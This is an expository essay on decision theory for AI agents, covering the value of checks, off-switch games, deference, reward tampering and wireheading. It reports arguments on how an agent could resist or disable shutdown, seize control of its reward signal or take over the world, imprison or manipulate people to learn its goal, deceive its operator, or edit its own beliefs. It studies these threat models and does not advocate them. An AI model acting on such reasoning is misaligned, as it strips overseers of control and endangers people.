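Even if burning the star for one more check is better than halting, a maximiser takes the best action available, which may be to save the energy for a better check later. Suppose the agent has ten units of energy. A crude check uses one unit and catches half of all faults. A fine check would use all ten units and catch 9,999 faults in 10,000, but the agent hasn't finished designing the instrument. Ten crude checks, if their errors were independent, would leave about a thousandth of the original doubt, while the fine check would leave a ten-thousandth. Even one crude check now would leave too little energy for the fine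 check, so the agent saves its energy and works on the design.

If the design fails, the agent can still use the energy for crude checks, so it has lost nothing by waiting. This holds only if the energy can be stored. Sunlight that falls on the workshop roof is lost unless the agent uses or stores it, so the agent may as well use any surplus for crude checks. An agent short of resources would therefore save what energy it could and run crude checks only with the rest.

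An agent that hoards resources may still be very active. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space would have reason to gather resources from far beyond it. It could use them to build computers to find better uses for what was inside the region, and to build stronger defences around it. For the paperclip agent, the region might be a workbench. Bostrom expects this gathering to end only when the accelerating expansion of the universe has carried the remaining matter out of reach. The agent would then have a fixed stock, and no reason to save any of it beyond the last useful check.

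The claim that "any measure with a positive effect beats halting" holds when the measure uses resources that have no better use. While better uses remain, the agent may look thrifty because it saves its resources for them, but those resources are still unavailable to everyone else, whether they are steel in its warehouse or steel in its furnace.

### Checks that share a blind spot

The d in the rule must include only doubt that the check can reduce. A perfect deception matches success in every observable detail, so f is zero and the check has no value. Skyrms finds the same condition in Ramsey's unpublished note, where evidence has positive value unless it is irrelevant to the hypothesis that matters for the decision.

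An instrument can also miss less extreme faults. Suppose that 1% of the agent's initial doubt concerns hairline cracks, which its camera can never see. The camera catches other faults with probability 0.9, as before. After four clean camera checks, the doubt about visible faults has fallen to about 1 millionth, but the doubt about cracks is still about 101 millionths. A fifth camera check is worth 0.9 millionths of the goal's value. An X-ray check that finds nine cracks in ten is worth about 91 millionths, a hundred times as much. After ten clean camera checks, the X-ray check is worth a hundred million times as much as another camera check.

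An agent that treated its camera checks as independent would put its total doubt at about one millionth, when the true figure was about a hundred times higher. Ferguson and Hardwick (2016), in *Stopping rules for proofreading*, let the chance of catching a misprint vary between readings, which allows for a proofreader who improves or tires. They still assume that each reading detects the remaining misprints independently. A misspelling that the proofreader believes to be correct breaks that assumption, because he will pass it every time.

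An agent whose checks share blind spots therefore needs new kinds of check. Simple instruments such as the camera remove most of the doubt they can within a few uses, and the agent then needs an X-ray machine to reduce the rest. If it suspects that the same software error affects both, it also needs a separately designed computer. Each new check is likely to need more equipment than the last, so this agent may use far more resources than one that could simply repeat a good inspection.

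None of these instruments can detect a perfect deception. If the agent gives even a tiny probability to a new instrument exposing the deception in time for a repair, building it is worthwhile if doing so uses no resources, but almost certainly not if each attempt uses up a millionth of the goal's value.

### Evidence that could change no action

An agent that cares about the world gains nothing from evidence that could not change what it does, however much the evidence would change its credence. (An agent that values its own credence may still gain from such evidence.) The agent with a camera pointed at clips it can never replace is an example. Evidence can also be useless when the clips are within reach.

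Suppose the agent cannot repair individual clips and can only melt the whole batch and start again. It believes the current batch has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, while a new batch would have a 2% chance. A free test raises an alarm for 90% of faulty batches, but also for 9% of good ones. An alarm would raise the agent's doubt about the current batch tenfold, to about 1%, but a new batch would still be twice as risky. The test is therefore worth nothing, because the agent would keep the current batch whether or not the alarm was raised.

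Two such tests with independent errors add about 0.0006 to the agent's expected probability of success, because if both raise an alarm, the doubt rises to about 9% and melting the batch becomes the better choice. An agent that considered one test at a time would see no gain in the first and might never reach the second. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes such cases, in which looking one step ahead favours stopping but looking two steps ahead favours going on. A capable maximiser would compare whole programmes of tests, so in some situations it would keep checking even though the rule for a single check implies stopping.

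Checks have no value once the agent can no longer affect the outcome. Suppose a customer collects the clips at noon and the goal concerns only what he receives. A minute before noon, even a one-in-a-million doubt is reason to run a free test if there is still time to fix a fault. A minute after noon, the agent may have the same doubt, but no test result can change what the customer received.

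## Agents that do not know what their reward function is

The paperclip agent may have counted its clips correctly and still not know whether making a plastic one earns reward. How such an agent behaves depends largely on whether it expects to learn more about its reward function, and from whom.

### An agent that waits to learn its goal

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an extreme case that he calls a resource-gathering agent. Let u be a utility function that counts paperclips. The agent's utility is u if a certain future observation X occurs, and −u if it does not. X has a probability of one half, and the agent cannot influence it. For X, Armstrong suggests a fact about a distant galaxy whose light has yet to arrive. Until the light arrives, the agent cannot tell whether it will want paperclips made or destroyed.

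Suppose the agent holds R units of resources, and each unit is enough to make one paperclip or destroy one. The world already contains plenty of clips, and u counts the change from today's number. If the agent waits for X, it can reach +R under either function:

EU(hold R units) = ½ × R + ½ × R = R

A paperclip that it makes now will turn out to be worth either +1 or −1:

EU(make one clip now) = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0

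Making the clip also uses up a unit of steel, so the agent's expected utility falls to R − 1 and it makes none. Each extra unit of steel adds 1 to its expected utility, so it gathers as much steel as it can.

If the agent never learned X, its resources would be worthless to it, because the gains under u would cancel the losses under −u. Seeing X is therefore worth R, by the formula for the value of information. If the agent needed a telescope to see the galaxy, it would spend up to R units building one.

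Armstrong points out that this agent still has a special interest in paperclips. He imagines a committee that sets the proper number of paperclips in the world. The agent would try desperately to become the committee's president, because the president could raise or lower the number, whichever turned out to be right. It would care much less about leading a similar committee for staples.

Armstrong's improved version has a probability distribution P over many utility functions, with P(u) = P(−u) for every function u. Each function cancels its opposite, so the agent currently has no preference between any two outcomes, but it still accumulates resources for when it learns what to do with them. The functions have to be varied, because if they were all slight variations on counting paperclips, the agent would behave much like the original one. Armstrong suggests giving simpler functions more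 weight, and proposes using the agent as a standard for comparing how much other agents accumulate, or as a model of behaviour to avoid.

### How a small doubt can remove a ceiling

Armstrong specifies that the candidates must be actual utility functions, with fixed scales. Multiplying an agent's only utility function by ten changes none of its choices, but multiplying one of several candidates by ten makes the agent care ten times as much about the possibility that this candidate is the right one.

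Uncertainty about its reward function can lead an agent with a bounded goal to act as if the goal had no bound. Suppose the paperclip agent has a credence of 0.999 that its utility is 1 if there are at least 32 clips and 0 otherwise, and a credence of 0.001 that its utility equals the number of clips that exist. With 32 clips, its expected utility is 0.999 + 0.001 × 32 = 1.031. Each further clip adds 0.001, without limit. The agent would therefore keep making clips even if it were certain that it had 32 good ones and almost certain that more would add no utility.

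If the more probable function required exactly 32 clips, making more would reduce the agent's expected reward from that function by 0.999. The agent would still make more if it could make over 1,031 in total, because the expected gain from the less probable function would then exceed that loss. If no candidate function could exceed 1, the agent would keep its 32 clips, because the less probable function could add at most 0.001. So a designer who leaves an agent unsure of its goal has to limit the reward from every candidate function, including the unlikely ones.

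### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of its reward function and can learn nothing more about it can replace the candidate functions with their probability-weighted average and behave exactly as before. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that this standard result fails once a person can switch the agent off, because the person's decision is evidence about the reward.

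Their model has a human and a robot. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what it is. It is considering an action that would be worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

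A rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is at least zero and switches it off otherwise. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), whatever U turns out to be. This number is never less than U, so its average is never less than the average of U. It is also never less than 0, so its average is at least 0 too. Putting the two together gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected utility of waiting, and the right side is that of the better alternative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. It avoids the harm of acting when U is negative and keeps the benefit that switching off would lose when U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that the same reasoning underlies the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

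In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

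The result depends on Alice's decision reflecting her preferences. If a lightning strike had a 40% chance of shutting Rob down before the booking, whatever Alice wanted, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Rob would do better to book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that treats the human's decision as this kind of random event never gains by leaving the switch working.

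If Rob is fairly confident that Alice wants the booking, asking is still the best choice, but by a smaller margin. If the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount between −10 and 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants it. Booking then has an expected utility of 40, and asking has 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to offer the toddler a large red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler would be unlikely to know when to press it.

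To study less extreme cases, they model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's doubt and with how closely the human's decisions track U. The second term is what the robot would lose by being overruled at random.

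If a robot has no doubt about its reward, the variance is zero and only the loss from the human's mistakes remains. Unless the robot's expected utility is exactly zero, any chance that the human will wrongly overrule it is enough to make it stop waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch if the human is not fully rational.

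Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot with a noisy indication of what the human wants is most useful when its doubt matches the real uncertainty. More doubt gives it a stronger reason to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the extreme case as a robot that defers so readily that it is too inefficient to help anyone.

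Obedience does not always serve the human best, either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a finding by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others that a robot acting on the preferences it infers can outperform one that follows literal instructions when the person giving them is not perfectly rational. This is a reason to build a robot that sometimes overrides people, but only if its inferences are good.

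### When an answer would not change the choice

Neth gives two reasons why a robot that doubts its goal might still not defer. One is that it might not value learning. The theorem about free information applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will revise their credences by Bayes' rule. Exact revision can require more computation than any real machine has, and a sensible machine would also allow for faults in its reasoning. If it gives any probability to such failures, it should refuse free information in some situations. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome can also refuse free information, because it might mislead them.

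This shows that the guarantee has exceptions, but not that the robot would often encounter one. Neth gives numbers for the other reason, which applies even to a perfect maximiser.

Suppose Rob is 90% confident that Alice wants the hotel, as in the second version of the example, but Alice's answer has a probability ε of being the opposite of what she wants. The line may be noisy, or she may be deceiving Rob or herself. If Rob commits to doing whatever she says, the expected utility is

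0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Deferring is worth less than 40, the value of booking at once, when ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, it is worth about 39.7. If Alice says no, Rob still thinks there is a 15.5% chance she wants the hotel. Booking it would then have an expected utility of about 2.8, which is better than doing nothing.

So if Rob were free to listen and then decide, it would book the hotel whatever Alice said. Listening would do no harm and no good, like testing a batch of paperclips that the agent would keep anyway. Deferring would do harm by Rob's estimate, because it commits Rob to a decision it expects to be worse. Neth points out this difference between deferring and learning, which disappears in the original game because Alice never makes a mistake there.

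The designers made Rob uncertain so that they would not have to specify Alice's preferences correctly. But whether Rob asks now depends on its starting probabilities, and Neth sees no reason to think these are easier to get right. Ignoring a doubtful "no" is sensible if Rob's 90% confidence is well founded, but if it isn't, the same reasoning could lead a more powerful system to carry out an irreversible plan without asking. Neth's example, borrowed from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

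In Neth's model, Alice is as likely to give the wrong answer about a hotel she would love as about one she would barely like. In the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. Neth's assumption is a better fit for errors caused by garbled messages, while the other is a better fit for slips of judgement. How often a real robot would refuse to defer depends partly on which kind of error is more common, which cannot be determined from either model.

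### Influencing the answer

Asking about a goal can go wrong in another way if the agent can affect what it learns. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) gives the example of an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent assigns a probability of one half each to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. Without asking which is right, it would cause three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

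If the agent asks, it will either learn that cakes are right and bake one, for a utility of 1, or learn that deaths are right and cause three, for a utility of 3. The average is 2, so a well-designed agent asks. A badly designed agent would judge its future actions by its present, undecided values, by which a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking would then average 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from causing three deaths without asking, so it would refuse to ask.

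Even an agent without this fault may avoid asking if its values change only when it receives an answer. Suppose it can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking would give it a utility of 1, while not asking still offers 1.5. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would choose to ask. Similarly, a paperclip agent might choose to ask a customer who was likely to say that plastic counts.

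Armstrong's remedy is a condition on the agent's credences. Let C(u) be the claim that u is the correct utility function. For every action a and every fact h, the condition is

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

The agent may expect to change its mind, but no action can shift its credence in a predictable direction. If it already knows what the answer will be, its credence must already match that answer. An agent that meets this condition and judges future actions by its future values has nothing to gain from manipulating the answer. It also asks about its values only if the answer could improve a decision. Armstrong admits that it is not clear how to build such an agent.

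### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision about the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, use those sources to learn about its goal, and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, develops this into an objection associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its example, an AI gives equal probability to three utility functions, and no single outcome is close to the best for all of them. The AI begins to pursue the first. When its programmers approach the shutdown button, it concludes that the first function is wrong and gives each of the other two a probability of one half.

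Suppose the AI's best compromise would achieve 0.4 of the maximum under either remaining reward function. If it shuts down, people will achieve 0.6 under whichever function is correct. Shutting down is then better than compromising, even though the AI could do better than people if it knew which function was correct.

But the AI can also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then achieve the maximum of 1. If the study succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the AI with its compromise, this plan is worth

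q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6q

It is better than shutting down if q is above one third. So an AI that expects to learn enough later has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still unsure.

An AI that studies people to learn its reward function may harm them severely. In an exchange with Russell published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that the AI's best course is to "extract all the tangled info from the humans" and then act on its own. The AI counts harm to people against the study only if some of its candidate reward functions give weight to that harm. If the candidates differ only in which colour of paperclip they reward, the AI loses nothing it values by imprisoning everyone to question them.

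A designer might try to avoid the problem by making the AI believe that no observation can reveal the correct function. But the AI defers to people because it expects them to act in ways that suit the correct function, which would let it learn about the function by watching them. To believe that no observation can reveal the function, it would have to think that what people do is unrelated to it, and then it would have no reason to defer. Arbital adds that once an AI has learned all it can, it will average over any remaining doubt and pursue the result like an ordinary fixed goal.

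Russell replies that the example's assumptions guarantee the bad outcome, because an AI that considers only three colours of paperclip assigns zero probability to everything people actually want. No sensible designer, he says, would start it off that way. He also argues that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so unless the AI is certain that observing is harmless, the off-switch result implies that it should announce its plan and wait. He adds that even an AI that ended up with a slightly wrong utility function might give people 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve on their own.

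His point about announcing the plan holds only if people's decisions are right by the standard of the AI's candidate functions. In Yudkowsky's case, people would switch the AI off because its candidates are all bad, which would be a mistake by the standard of those candidates. Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone can yet write a learning rule that would end up close to human values, however much evidence the AI collects.

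According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. If the correct reward function is among the candidates the AI considers and the evidence favours it, the AI's eventual independence may do little harm. If it is not among them, more learning won't add it. Yudkowsky's objection therefore shows that doubt about the goal is not enough to keep an AI correctable, but it does not show that the learning Russell is relying on must fail.

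### Rewards the agent never sees

Many goals concern things that the agent will never observe. A donor in Dominica who pays to prevent malaria in Africa will usually not see whose life they saved. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents that do not perceive their reward directly but may be able to estimate it through an experiment, possibly one that uses a lot of resources.

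Replacing the unseen reward with its expected value, given what the agent has observed, leaves the expected utility of any plan unchanged but changes the agent's regret. Regret is the gap between the expected utility the agent achieves and what an agent that knew the true environment from the start would achieve.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons a hundred times. One button gives a reward of 1 each time and the other gives 0, but the agent never observes the reward or anything else that depends on which button is which. It considers each button equally likely to be the rewarding one, so it expects a total reward of 50 whatever it does. An agent that knew the right button would collect 100, so the regret is 50.

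If we replace the reward with its expected value, every press is worth 0.5, and the total is still 50. But the informed agent also gets 0.5 for each press, because the new reward doesn't depend on what that agent knows. The regret falls to zero, although the first agent is no better at finding the right button, so the regret no longer measures what that agent loses through ignorance.

A maximiser would make the same choices with either version of the reward. It has no reason to look for the right button, since no search could find it. Knowledge would be valuable when regret is large, but the agent may have no way to get it.

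Kosoy therefore restricts attention to rewards that depend on something an experiment could detect. For every reward of this kind, some experiment gives a correct estimate on average. With further assumptions, including that the experiment does not take too long on average, Kosoy proves a limit on how large the agent's regret can become. (Krueger and colleagues have run experiments on the special case in which seeing the reward has a fixed price.)

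One of Kosoy's examples is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see every ball clearly but does not know which metal is heavier. Once it finds out, it can sort by colour and no longer needs the scales.

Sometimes the agent cannot look at its reward without destroying it. In another of Kosoy's examples, a paperclip maximiser works levers on a closed box in which machinery shapes scrap metal. It can open a shutter to see the result, but this sends the machinery out of control and ruins the metal. The agent should open the shutter now and then to learn what the levers do, but otherwise keep it closed so that the machinery can make paperclips, even though the agent cannot see them.

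### When the search ends

An agent has no reason to keep trying to learn its reward function once no answer it could get would change what it does, even if it is still very unsure.

Suppose the paperclip agent has 31 steel clips and one plastic one, and a credence of 0.7 that plastic counts. Replacing the plastic clip with a steel one would cost 0.001 in utility. The agent can leave the batch alone, replace the clip at once, or ask the customer and replace the clip only if necessary:

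| What the agent does | Expected utility, before the cost of asking |
|---|---|
| Leaves the plastic clip | 0.7 |
| Replaces it without asking | 0.999 |
| Asks, then replaces it if plastic does not count | 0.9997 |

The answer is worth at most 0.0007, despite the 30% doubt. If the replacement cost nothing, the answer would be worth nothing, because a steel clip is acceptable on either reading. An agent does not need to know which reading of its goal is right if it can satisfy every plausible one at once.

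Resolving a much smaller doubt can be worth more if the readings require incompatible actions. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the customer wants exactly 32 clips, but there is a 1% chance that the order was for exactly 23. No batch satisfies both. If the agent doesn't ask, it delivers 32 and its expected utility is 0.99. A reliable answer would raise this to 1, so it is worth 0.01, about fourteen times as much as the answer about plastic.

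The rule for when another check is worth the resources it uses also applies to questions. If asking uses no resources, the agent may want a second customer to confirm what the first one said, and may want to model both customers better in case they misunderstood the question.

The agent keeps acting after this search ends. When Armstrong's resource-gathering agent sees its galaxy, it begins to spend what it has gathered. A paperclip agent that has learned only steel counts still has to check that the clip it took for steel isn't painted plastic.

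## How agents without this doubt behave

Doubt is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to use up many resources. The table compares agents that each differ from the original paperclip agent in one respect. All of them maximise expected utility and place no value on unused resources.

| Agent | What more resources could do for it |
|---|---|
| Has a bounded goal and some doubt | Pay for a check that might lead to a repair |
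| Has a bounded goal and no doubt | Nothing, but halting does nothing for it either |
| Has an unbounded goal and no doubt | Produce more of what it values |
| Values its reward signal over a long future | Protect the signal |
| Values its reward signal for one episode in a sealed room | Nothing, unless they are in the room |
| Values its own credence of success | Little, except to protect a belief it has altered |

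### Certain of success

If the paperclip agent has a credence of exactly 1 that its 32 clips are good and will stay good, another check has no value to it. But it also has no reason to prefer halting to any other action that leaves the clips alone, including melting down a steelworks. Gallow makes the general point in *Instrumental Divergence* that if an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, all acts are equally rational for it.

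The agent's next action depends on how its program breaks ties. If it picks at random from a thousand actions that leave the clips intact, one of which is halting, it has a 0.1% chance of halting. A programmer could make it stop by adding a rule that ties always go to halting. The same rule would not stop an agent with a doubt of one in a trillion, because a check with no downside would be very slightly better than halting, so the two would not tie.

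The agent also has to be certain about the future. If its goal is for 32 good clips to exist at the end of every year, it may have no doubt about today's clips but still predict that a fire could destroy them, so it would guard the clips instead of inspecting them.

### Goals without a ceiling

An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips that exist has a reason to acquire more steel even when it has no doubt about that number. If it knows for certain that there are a million paperclips, another kilogram of steel would still let it make about a thousand more, which would raise its utility by the same amount.

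A small loss per action that soon stops an agent from checking may have almost no effect on an agent that wants as much as possible. If each check means losing a millionth of the goal's value, the checking agent in the earlier example stops after four clean checks, because each check is worth about a tenth as much as the last. But each new paperclip is worth as much as the one before, so if making a clip means losing a millionth of the clip's value, the paperclip agent carries on until it runs out of material.

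Bostrom gives an example of such an agent, which wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. Gallow quotes his claim that it would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources, but objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. The agent can't calculate while it is acquiring computers. Suppose its computer produces one digit per second, and building a second computer would interrupt the work for 100 seconds. With T seconds left, the agent gets T digits if it keeps calculating and 2 × (T − 100) if it builds first, so building is better only if T is more than 200.

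Gallow also gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. An agent with an unbounded goal therefore seeks resources when it has time to benefit from them, as an agent calculating pi would if it had centuries to work.

### An agent that values its reward signal

An agent whose utility is the total reward it receives cares whether its reward signal will last, not whether the signal is genuine. It might misremember past rewards, but it can't change them, so only doubt about future rewards affects its decisions.

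Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent could come to pursue its signal in this way even if its designers meant the signal to stand for something else. Michael Cohen explains the steps in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

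The number on the box and the number the camera sees explain the agent's past rewards equally well. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the reward matches the paper, it depends on what the camera sees, and the agent will do best by controlling that. If designers pressed a button to mark such rewards as invalid, the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which fits the evidence just as well.

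Even after the agent controls the image, people might take the paper away, or a comet might hit the camera. Cohen says the agent would raise the probability of maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ if it could. The gain is less than a millionth, but as with the paperclips, no gain is too small to count. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, he adds that the agent can always use more energy to strengthen the defences around its sensors, and it could eventually leave people with none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, he and his co-authors conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

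The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests these hypotheses when the answer is worth having.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. Testing costs it little.
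5. Some course of action open to it would let it take control of its reward, by taking over the world if necessary.
6. It can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it.

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get a reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that somebody could tamper with, so the program would never test the theory. The fourth assumption fails for an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards, because an experiment would take up too much of that time.

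The agent runs the experiment because it is unsure what its reward function rewards, and it builds defences because it is unsure whether the reward will last. Settling the first doubt does not remove the second. Cohen says that even an agent that was sure its reward came from the box might seek power to make certain that the world went well.

### Would a trained agent want its reward?

One objection comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The host of Hear This Idea explains it by suggesting that training a system may be more like breeding from whichever dog performs best than like giving a dog treats. Dogs bred this way need not know that anyone is selecting them, let alone want to be selected.

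Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to treat some observation as evidence of what it should be doing. In a new video game, that observation might be the score on the screen. The agent can interfere with it whether or not anyone calls it a reward. He accepts that a narrowly trained system might simply aim to win at chess.

Cohen's reply is convincing for agents that keep learning their goals after deployment. It is less convincing for a system that receives no score after training and may just keep doing what it was trained to do. Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use in some settings. That is a prediction about which agents people will want to build, so it does not show that every capable agent would protect a reward signal.

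The host also points out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet few people make this their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a trait only in real lives. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test behaviour in imagined situations, so it could have prepared people to use sperm banks before any existed.

Gallow objects to Bostrom on more general grounds. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires has no overall bias towards acquiring resources, though it has some bias towards acts that leave less to chance or keep more choices open. This result does not apply directly to an agent known to want its reward signal. But Gallow's distinction between what is useful and what is worth pursuing still applies, because an attempt to seize resources can fail. Cohen agrees that an agent too weak to take over would be unwise to try, since people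 would switch it off.

Cohen expects rival agents to cooperate rather than keep each other in check. A defence against comets would protect both agents' reward signals, and neither would gain by leaving resources for people. But he thinks an agent almost certain of permanent reward would avoid untried actions, such as taking its own computer apart. Some ways of reducing its doubt would therefore be too risky.

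### An agent whose reward ends with the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that values its reward signal but has no use for power in the outside world. The agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1.

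BoMAI tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing. The agent could try to persuade the operator to do something outside, but by the time the operator did it, the agent would already have received all its reward for the episode.

BoMAI can still be unsure whether the operator will like its next answer, but it has no way to use a power station outside the room to reduce that doubt in time. It may still seek power inside the room.

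An agent with a short horizon may have less reason to protect its reward signal, even when it isn't in a sealed room. Suppose the signal gives a reward of 1 per step and has a 0.001 chance per step of failing permanently. The agent can spend 50 steps building a shield that cuts this chance to 0.0001, but it receives no reward during those steps.

| Steps left | Expected reward without the shield | Expected reward with the shield |
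|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 5,995 |

The agent builds the shield when it has 10,000 steps left, but not when it has 100. Cohen warns in the interview that an agent interested only in the next hour's reward might break the clock that marks the end of the hour. The horizon therefore has to be shorter than the time it would take to break the clock.

BoMAI could also suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the episode. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into having the number changed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience fits this theory as well as the intended one.

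To make the theory less likely, Cohen and colleagues penalise models of the world that need more memory to predict rewards within an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's starting probability by a number β below 1. They assume that an accurate model that also follows the outside world during the episode needs more memory than one that follows only the room. They prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

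"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" supports the assumption by reporting that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This evidence is only loosely related to the assumption. The proof also does not cover how BoMAI behaves before it settles, and no real computer could run the full algorithm. Even after it settles, BoMAI might deceive the operator, because it is rewarded for convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

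### An agent that values its own credence

Suppose an agent's utility is its credence that it has made 32 good clips, and that credence is now 0.999. Inspecting the clips without being able to repair them would leave its expected credence unchanged. Inspecting and repairing them might raise it to 0.9999. Editing its memory to include a perfect inspection would raise it to 1 and might take only a few lines of code. The agent prefers the edit unless the resources needed for it reduce utility by at least 0.0001 more than those needed for inspection and repair.

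Some agents of this kind can benefit from evidence alone. If the agent's utility is 1 when its credence is above 0.9995 and 0 otherwise, the earlier camera inspection gives it a 99.91% chance of success even without repairs. A reliable edit still gives it a higher chance.

The edit is wireheading because it raises the agent's credence without improving any clip. An agent that values its reward signal would have no reason to make it. When the host of Hear This Idea asks whether an agent might erase its memory of missed rewards, Cohen replies that doing so would not get the agent more reward under any model of the world.

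An agent may need few resources to alter a belief but could need many to keep it altered. If the agent values its credence over a long future, it has a reason to stop anyone from restoring its old memory. It would have to arrange protection before the edit or leave itself aware of the danger, because if it also made itself certain that it would stay certain, it would see no need for protection.

### Learning from reward without rigging it

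In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter propose an agent that treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function instead of valuing the reward itself. This alone does not prevent wireheading, because the agent can still rig the evidence.

One example is a chess agent that can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. With an accurate sensor, losing has an expected utility of −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. But if it lost and rigged its sensor to read 1, it would become certain that losing is worth 1, because only the second function fits that reading. If it evaluates this plan using those later beliefs, the plan has an expected utility of 1.

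To block such plans, the agent compares two probabilities for each state s and reward r. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will read r, and C(r | s) is the probability that the state is really worth r, given its current credences about the utility function. It may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state the action might lead to. When the agent loses with a rigged sensor, the probability of a reading of 1 is 1, but the probability that losing is worth 1 is only 1/3. The agent may not take that action.

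For the actions that remain, the expected utility is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states s and utility functions u, B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and C(u) is the agent's current credence in u. The reward reading no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. As with Armstrong's condition on credences, the agent can still learn from rewards, but no action can shift its beliefs in a predictable direction.

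Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor settings. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the rule allowed the constrained agent to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the two probabilities to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and how to guarantee this in a complex agent is an open question. Another problem is the utility function "whatever my sensor reads". It fits every observation, and Cohen and colleagues say no evidence can refute it, so the designer has to exclude it or give it very little weight.

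Even if the method works, it does not remove doubt about the facts. An agent that cares about the paperclips themselves no longer has a reason to rig the counter, but it still has a reason to inspect the clips.

### The price of built-in certainty

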